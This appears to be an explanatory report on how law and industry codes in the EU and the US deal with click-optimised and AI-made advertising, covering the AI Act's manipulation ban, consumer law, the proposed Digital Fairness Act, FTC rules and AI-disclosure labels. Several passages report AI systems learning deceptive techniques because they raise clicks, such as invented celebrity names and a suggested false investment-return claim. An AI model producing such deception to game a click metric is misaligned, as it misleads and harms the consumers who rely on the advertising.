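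Even when victims leave, the platform's loss can be far smaller than theirs. Facebook earned a worldwide average of $3.18 a month per user in early 2022, a rate of about $38 a year. If a scam takes $1,000 from someone who then quits Facebook, the company loses about $38 of revenue over the next year, less than 4% of what the victim lost.

In an auction like Google's, this difference can determine whether the scam appears. Suppose the scam would bring the platform $30 per thousand impressions and one impression in 10,000 produces a victim. If β includes only the revenue lost when victims leave, it is $3.80 per thousand impressions and the scam scores $26.20. Including the victims' own losses raises β to $100, so the score falls to −$70 and the advertisement doesn't run. The platform would need reports from victims or their banks to calculate those losses, because it couldn't work them out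 from clicks or revenue.

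## Laws, industry codes and labels for AI-made advertisements

A platform has little commercial reason to count its users' losses, but the law can make the platform or the advertiser pay for them. Several European Union laws might restrict advertisements optimised for clicks.

Suppose a shoe shop offers a genuine 20% discount. Its software tests hundreds of banners and picks one with a background that flashes red and yellow twice a second, because it raises the click-through rate from 1.0% to 1.3%. The price is correct, the link leads to the shoes, and the flashing stays within the accessibility limit of three flashes a second. The banner deceives nobody, but it annoys people and makes the article beside it harder to read.

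### The AI Act's ban on harmful manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans some manipulative uses of AI. According to the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, all of these conditions must hold:

1. A company sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
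3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people decide something they otherwise would not have.
4. The resulting behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

The maximum fine for breaking the ban is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Because the fines are so large, the Commission wants authorities to interpret the ban narrowly. Its guidelines aren't legally binding, as an official says in BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI*, so courts may interpret the Act differently.

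The shoe banner meets the first condition if the shop's software counts as AI, but it probably fails the other three. Its flashing background is easy to see, whereas the guidelines' example of rapid image flashes that influence purchases refers to images that appear too briefly for people to notice. EU law already bans that technique in television and video advertising, as the European Audiovisual Observatory notes.

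The guidelines also list "misdirection" (drawing attention to one thing so that people overlook another) as a subliminal technique. The flashing might count as misdirection if it kept shoppers from seeing the conditions of the offer. In this example, it only distracts them from an article, and anyone who looks at the banner can still read the price and decide freely.

The harm is also too small for the ban to apply. The Commission gives temporary discomfort as an example of minor physical harm. The number of people affected counts in the assessment, but the effect on each individual must still be significant. An advertisement that slightly annoys ten million people therefore falls outside the ban.

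A faster banner that caused a seizure would do serious harm. It might not meet the requirement that the harm result from a distorted decision, because a person with photosensitive epilepsy can have a seizure without deciding anything.

*Recital 29* (European Commission), a note in the Act's preamble, adds that common and legitimate advertising practices that comply with the law are not in themselves harmful manipulation. Other laws therefore determine which advertising is legitimate.

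The ban could still matter for systems that learn from clicks, because it doesn't require anyone to intend the manipulation. The guidelines say that a system, such as one trained by reinforcement learning, may learn deceptive techniques because they improve its performance. Similarly, Kuaishou's engineers found that training on clicks could reward invented celebrity names. But a false statement that a model produces incidentally may not fall under the ban, particularly if the model's supplier has warned users and taken suitable precautions.

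A video notification with an invented celebrity wastes a few seconds of the user's time, so it would still not meet the test of significant harm. A false promise of investment returns, like the one Meta's software suggested to a Reuters reporter, could meet it because victims may lose their savings. A single suggestion that never ran in an advertisement is a weak basis for a case, but a system that regularly made scams more convincing would be a plausible target for legal action.

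Article 5(1)(b) separately bans AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, but again only where significant harm is likely. The Commission gives the example of software that targets people in poor postcodes with advertisements for predatory financial products. A system that disadvantages such people by accident doesn't automatically break the rule. Loneliness doesn't count as a specific economic situation, although exploiting it may fall under the general ban.

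### Consumer law and misleading presentation

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, adopted in 2005, treats a practice as unfair if it falls short of professional diligence, meaning the care consumers can reasonably expect from a trader, and is likely to materially distort the average consumer's economic behaviour. The directive does not require significant harm. It also bans misleading and aggressive practices and lists some practices that are always unfair, including false claims that an offer will end very soon and paid promotions presented as ordinary articles.

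An authority only has to prove that a practice is likely to change people's behaviour, not that it has done so. Even accurate information can be misleading if its presentation distorts people's decisions, according to the summary of case law in the European Commission's AI guidelines. If the shoe banner had "20% off" in huge letters and excluded most of the shop's shoes in tiny ones, the directive could apply even though every word was true.

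Under the Commission's 2021 guidance on the directive, the law protects the decision to click on a link as well as the decision to buy. The shop's own test shows that flashing adds three clicks per thousand impressions. But a practice breaks the law only if it also appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, and the extra clicks may just mean that more people noticed the banner.

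Click tests could give regulators evidence in some cases. Suppose a shop tested an advertisement saying an offer "ends tonight" against one giving the real closing date, and kept the false deadline because it drew 30% more clicks. The shop's records would then show that the claim affected consumers and that the shop knew it did.

Some scholars want to extend the directive beyond this kind of provable distortion. The DSA Observatory's *Policy Brief DFA* (2026) proposes treating the exploitation of "digital asymmetry" or digital vulnerability as a breach of professional diligence. This could cover a seller that uses millions of click records to find weaknesses that its customers don't know they have. It might even cover the flashing banner, although a court would need a way to distinguish exploitation from ordinary attempts to get noticed.

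### Platforms' interfaces and advertisements to minors

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act bans online platforms from designing or running interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. The ban covers services that publish what their users supply, such as social networks and marketplaces. It usually does not apply to a newspaper that shows advertisements beside its own articles.

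*The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) explains that Article 25 also excludes practices covered by the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. A shop's advertisement to consumers is a commercial practice, so Article 25 probably does not cover the banner, even on Facebook.

Two other articles restrict how platforms choose who sees advertisements. A platform can't use profiling to target someone it knows with reasonable certainty to be a minor. It also can't target anyone with profiles based on sensitive data, such as health, religion or sexual orientation.

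Instagram would break the rule on minors if it used a 15-year-old's browsing history to select the shoe banner, but it could lawfully show 15-year-olds the same banner beside every post about running. The flashing doesn't affect whether the banner is lawful in either case, even though children may find it harder to ignore.

### The Digital Fairness Act proposal

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act to replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. Article 10 of the proposal would extend the ban on deceptive and manipulative interfaces from platforms to every trader with an online interface. The proposal would also let the Commission investigate large cross-border cases itself and impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

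The proposal would also ban ten designs in all circumstances. These include false low-stock claims, pre-ticked extras and nagging pop-ups (Stanciuc, 2026, *Digital Fairness Act*), as well as fake notifications and deliberately complicated ways to refuse (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026, *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*). A fixed list would spare regulators from having to prove that each design affects the average consumer. Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, argues that the need for such proof has let deceptive designs spread even where they were already illegal.

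Such a list could rule out some designs that a click-trained system would favour, such as a banner that imitates a message from the user's phone. It would not obviously help with the shoe banner, which doesn't hide or misstate any choice. The Commission could add designs to the list without new legislation. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, the legal scholars Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome this power and think it should also cover practices outside the internet.

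Article 17 deals with features that encourage compulsive use, such as automatic playback, endless scrolling and rewards for returning every day. It would mostly require companies to let users turn these features off. The Commission considered requiring them to be off by default but rejected this, partly because it might disrupt businesses and consumers' experience.

Domínguez de Olazábal objects that an off switch makes users responsible for protecting themselves, and expects it to frustrate them as cookie banners have. Among people who supported EU action in the Commission's consultation, 58% wanted such features to be off by default. People who answer consultations are unlikely to be typical, so this is weak evidence of what consumers in general want.

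The proposal restricts targeting less than the Commission first considered. The Commission's impact assessment favoured a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, Article 12 contains only the bans on profiling minors and using sensitive data. A betting company could therefore still target people based on non-sensitive signs of a recent losing streak, unless another rule prohibited it.

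The Digital Fairness Act is not yet law. The European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree on a text, and the rules would apply 12 months after it enters into force. The Digital Services Act took about 23 months from proposal to entry into force. At that pace, the Digital Fairness Act would apply from late 2029.

### American law on deceptive advertising

The United States has a broader and much shorter rule, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices. Under the Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably about something that is likely to affect their choices.

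According to the same statement, a misleading first contact can break the law even if the seller corrects it before the purchase. This matters for clickbait because a shop that advertises a $20 shoe and reveals the real price of $80 on its landing page has already gained the visit by deception.

Under American law, a practice that deceives nobody can still be unfair, but only if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. This test covers harm that is small for each person more readily than the AI Act does, because under the FTC's 1980 statement a small harm to many people can be substantial. But the statement excludes trivial harm and says that emotional effects won't ordinarily make a practice unfair, so the FTC would have difficulty acting against the shoe banner.

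| Law | Why the flashing banner probably escapes | A change that could bring it within the law |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | The flashing is visible and does no significant harm | AI-written lies promote a fraudulent investment |
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Shoppers can still make an informed decision | The discount has already ended |
| Digital Services Act | The design belongs to an advertisement, not to the platform's interface | A platform uses a child's profile to select the banner |
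| Digital Fairness Act (proposed) | The banner doesn't hide or misstate a choice | It imitates a notification |
| US Federal Trade Commission Act | It makes no misleading claim and causes no substantial injury | The discount has already ended |

The industry's Better Ads Standards come closer to covering this banner, because they restrict flashing animation on mobile websites. China's rules also regulate some advertising formats directly. Legislators may have good reasons to leave annoyance out of general consumer law, since people disagree about which advertisements are annoying and a court can't easily measure annoyance. Those reasons apply less to flashing, because software can count flashes.

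### What happened to clicks when researchers disclosed AI

Other rules require advertisers to disclose that they used AI. *The Impact of Visual Generative AI on Advertising Effectiveness*, a study by researchers from New York University (NYU) and Emory University, tested how disclosure affects clicks. The study, which NYU Stern summarises in *The AI Advertising Paradox*, compared advertising images made by human experts, expert images modified by AI, and images made from scratch by AI.

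The study combined controlled experiments with a field test on the Google Display Network, which places banners on websites and apps. In the field test, advertisements made entirely by AI had a 19% higher click-through rate than those made by experts, according to The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent*. NYU Stern gives the figure as "up to 19%". Using AI to modify an expert's image brought no significant improvement.

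The researchers suggest that AI works better when it sets the composition, colours and perspective itself. People found the modified images less realistic, which reduced their interest in buying. However, JD.com's ECC system raised clicks by editing existing advertisements.

The researchers also labelled some advertisements as made or edited with AI. The Decoder reports that these had a click-through rate about 31.5% lower than unlabelled advertisements by human experts. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the label, because the advertisements also differed in who had made the images.

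For every 1,000 clicks on the experts' advertisements, the field results imply about 1,190 on unlabelled, fully AI-made advertisements and about 685 on labelled AI advertisements. If the labelled advertisements were otherwise as attractive as the fully AI-made ones, the label reduced clicks by about 42%. If they were otherwise only as attractive as the AI-modified ones, which performed about as well as the experts', the label reduced clicks by about 31.5%.

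Another result in the study is better evidence that the label itself matters. People rated identical images lower when they knew that AI had made them, so the picture can't explain the difference. Ratings in an experiment may not translate directly into clicks, however.

The field figures may not apply to other products and websites. An advertising network's software can also learn to show each version of an advertisement to different people, so part of a difference in click-through rate may come from the audience. Attitudes to AI could change as labels become common, and people may learn to ignore the labels, as they have learned to ignore much online advertising.

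Some of the fully AI-made images behind the 19% gain changed the design of the product as well as its surroundings, and advertisements did best when AI had also designed the packaging. If a company kept its old packaging but advertised the new design, some of the additional clicks would come from showing a product that it doesn't sell.

### The IAB's case against labelling everything

The Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), an American trade body for digital advertising, cites the 31.5% figure in the second version of its disclosure framework, published on 18 August 2026. MediaPost's *IAB* (2026) quotes the IAB's argument that labels are worth their cost where AI could mislead people, but otherwise penalise "advertisers without protecting consumers".

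Labelling could be expensive for advertisers in an auction that multiplies bids by predicted CTR. If a label lowers an advertisement's predicted CTR by 31.5%, an advertiser that bid $1.00 per click needs to bid $1.46 (1 / 0.685) to keep the same score. A competitor that hides its use of AI can keep its bid at $1.00.

The penalty would be smaller if everyone complied. If a label reduced every AI-made advertisement's score by the same percentage, these advertisements would keep the same order relative to one another, although they would become less competitive with advertisements made by people. The IAB's argument therefore partly supports better enforcement. The IAB also assumes that people want labels only to avoid being misled, but some may prefer not to support companies that replace photographers and models with software.

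The framework asks whether the use of AI creates a material risk of misleading a reasonable consumer about what is authentic, factual or made by a person. Rijo (2026), in *AI ad labels cut click-through 31.5%, IAB framework cites NYU study*, describes how it applies this test:

| Use of AI | Label needed under the IAB framework? |
|---|---|
| A furniture shop generates pictures without photographing the product or the room | Yes |
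| A realistic AI-made influencer appears in paid advertisements | Yes |
| An authorised copy of a racing champion's voice narrates a recreated race as if recorded that day | Yes |
| A supplement company puts a real product photograph in front of an AI-made kitchen or gym | No |
| A car company removes safety equipment from a film of a stunt | No |
| AI writes headlines, slogans or product descriptions | Generally no |

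These distinctions make sense in many cases. A customer needs to know whether the sofa in a photograph exists, but few people would care whether AI removed dust from the picture.

The exemption for backgrounds is harder to defend as a general rule. JD.com's system uses the same technique as the supplement company, and its researchers warned that unsuitable backgrounds could mislead shoppers. A gym behind a jar of pills may suggest an effect on strength that the company couldn't legally claim in words. The framework's test could require a label in such a case, but an advertiser who follows the framework's example would leave the label off.

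The IAB framework exempts text, which is much of what current systems generate. Meta's AdLlama wrote only text, and the false claims in the Stanford simulation were also in text. A label wouldn't have corrected those claims, but it would have warned readers that the ads were AI-made, and the framework wouldn't usually call for one.

The framework is voluntary and has no penalties. It gives advertisers 60 days to name someone responsible for disclosure. Rijo identifies two cases in which the framework conflicts with binding rules, so following it doesn't guarantee compliance with the law.

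### Legal duties to disclose AI

New York's law on synthetic performers took effect on 9 June 2026. It requires advertisers to clearly disclose when they knowingly use an AI-made figure that looks like a human performer but not like any identifiable person. The law exempts audio advertisements, AI translation of a real performer's speech, and some advertising for films and games. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for later ones.

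These penalties are small compared with what a label might cost an advertiser. Suppose an advertiser expects 100,000 clicks, each worth 50 cents after advertising costs. If a label cut clicks by 31.5%, the advertiser would lose $15,750, so one that thought only about money would risk a $1,000 penalty. A well-known company might still comply to protect its reputation.

Companies in the EU have had to label authentic-looking AI content since 2 August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules*). Under Article 50 of the AI Act, suppliers of AI systems must add marks that software can detect, and companies that use the systems must tell people about deep fakes. The Act defines deep fakes as AI-made images, sound or video that resemble real people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic.

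This definition could include an AI-made picture of a real shoe on a real mountain, but not the red and yellow background of the shoe banner. Text must be labelled only if it informs the public about matters of public interest, so ordinary advertising copy usually needs no label. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, giving large advertisers a much stronger reason to comply than New York's penalties do.

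Platforms are adding their own conditions. In September 2026, Microsoft's advertising business began requiring advertisers to disclose synthetic content and preserve provenance data, according to *Microsoft Advertising sets rules for AI-generated ads* (Adegbola, 2026). Provenance data in a file describes where the file came from and how someone made or changed it. A platform can read this data automatically instead of guessing from the picture whether AI was involved, but the data can be lost when someone takes a screenshot or saves the file in another format.

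### Evidence on compliance

Early evidence suggests that few advertisers mention AI. In September 2026 Resemble AI, a company that sells software for detecting synthetic media, searched Meta's public advertising archive for the names of 509 companies. *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's software checked 37,768 images and videos and flagged 3,379 (8.9%) as made or altered with AI. The advertisement's text mentioned AI for only two of those.

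Resemble AI has a commercial interest in finding undisclosed AI, and it used its own product to search for it. If that product wrongly flagged 2% of the files without AI, about 700 of the 3,379 would be false alarms. But Resemble AI may also have missed some cases, because it didn't examine the sound in the main collection. In a separate set of betting and cryptocurrency advertisements, sound alone revealed 62 of 142 fakes.

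The result is much weaker as evidence that advertisers broke the law. Checking only the text misses labels inside the picture and labels that the platform adds beside it. The researchers also couldn't find out where most of the advertisements ran, so they couldn't tell which ones New York or EU law covered.

Many of the flagged files may not have needed a label. Resemble AI classified 70% of the fakes it examined as realistic, and 46% showed a person. New York's law would apply at most to the fakes that showed a person, and only if the performer didn't look like an identifiable person.

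Resemble AI checked 971 files for provenance data and found none. Advertisers may never have included it, or software may have removed it when they edited or uploaded the files. Microsoft's approach will help only if every program that handles a file preserves the data.

A regulator could measure compliance more reliably by asking a random sample of advertisers for their original files and production records. It could then compare the labels people saw with how the advertisements were made, without relying on an AI detector.

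### The International Chamber of Commerce code

The International Chamber of Commerce has published an advertising code since 1937, and many national self-regulatory bodies base their rules on it. The code requires advertising to be legal, decent, honest and truthful. Its eleventh edition, from 2024, also applies these standards to marketing that uses AI.

This approach avoids some of the problems with labels because it concerns the effect of an advertisement. A false claim about battery life breaks the code whether a person or a model wrote it. The code also covers misleading pictures, omissions and exaggeration. Under the code, advertisers should not abuse consumers' trust or exploit their lack of knowledge.

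That last rule could in principle cover manipulation that uses no false statement, but somebody usually has to notice the problem and complain to a national body, which then interprets the broad wording. People rarely complain about influence they haven't noticed, and a system that makes thousands of versions of an advertisement may have replaced the disputed one before anyone decides the case. National bodies can ask for an advertisement to be withdrawn, but most can't impose fines like those in the AI Act.

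### What an AI label leaves out

An AI label shows how an advertisement was made, which is often a poor guide to whether it is misleading. Suppose 100 of 1,000 advertisements are made with AI, and 10% of both the AI-made advertisements and the rest are misleading. If all the AI-made advertisements and no others were labelled, the labels would appear on 10 misleading advertisements and 90 that are not misleading, while another 90 misleading advertisements would have no label. Even if AI-made advertisements were three times as likely as the rest to be misleading, only 30 of the 120 misleading advertisements would be labelled.

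People might also trust unlabelled advertisements more once they are used to seeing labels. If so, the labelling rule would help dishonest advertisers who don't use AI, as well as those who use it secretly.

Labels are most useful when an advertisement misleads viewers by hiding that it was made with AI. Someone who watches a customer praise a face cream assumes that the customer exists and has tried it. If the customer was AI-generated, a clear label would correct that belief. Since 2024 an FTC rule has gone further by banning reviews and testimonials that present an invented reviewer as a real person. This is a better remedy than relying on viewers to notice a small label.

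Labelling an advertisement as AI-made doesn't inform people about the pressure it puts on them through a countdown that rushes them into buying, a loan offer aimed at someone in financial trouble or a flashing background. Under the European Commission's guidelines on manipulation, a labelled deep fake could still break the ban if it distorts behaviour and causes significant harm.

Optimising for clicks may also weaken the labels. If labels reduce clicks, software that can choose their size, colour and position will tend to make them hard to see. Many advertorials in the 2026 audit already had disclaimers that few readers would notice. Regulators could prevent this by requiring a fixed label design that the software cannot change.

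A regulator would learn more from information about how the system chose an advertisement. The Digital Services Act already requires very large platforms to keep a public archive that includes each advertisement, who paid for it, how many people it reached and the main targeting criteria. The archive doesn't have to include click rates, complaints or rejected versions. If it did, an investigator could check whether a platform's software chose a misleading version over an honest one, and how many more clicks the misleading one got.
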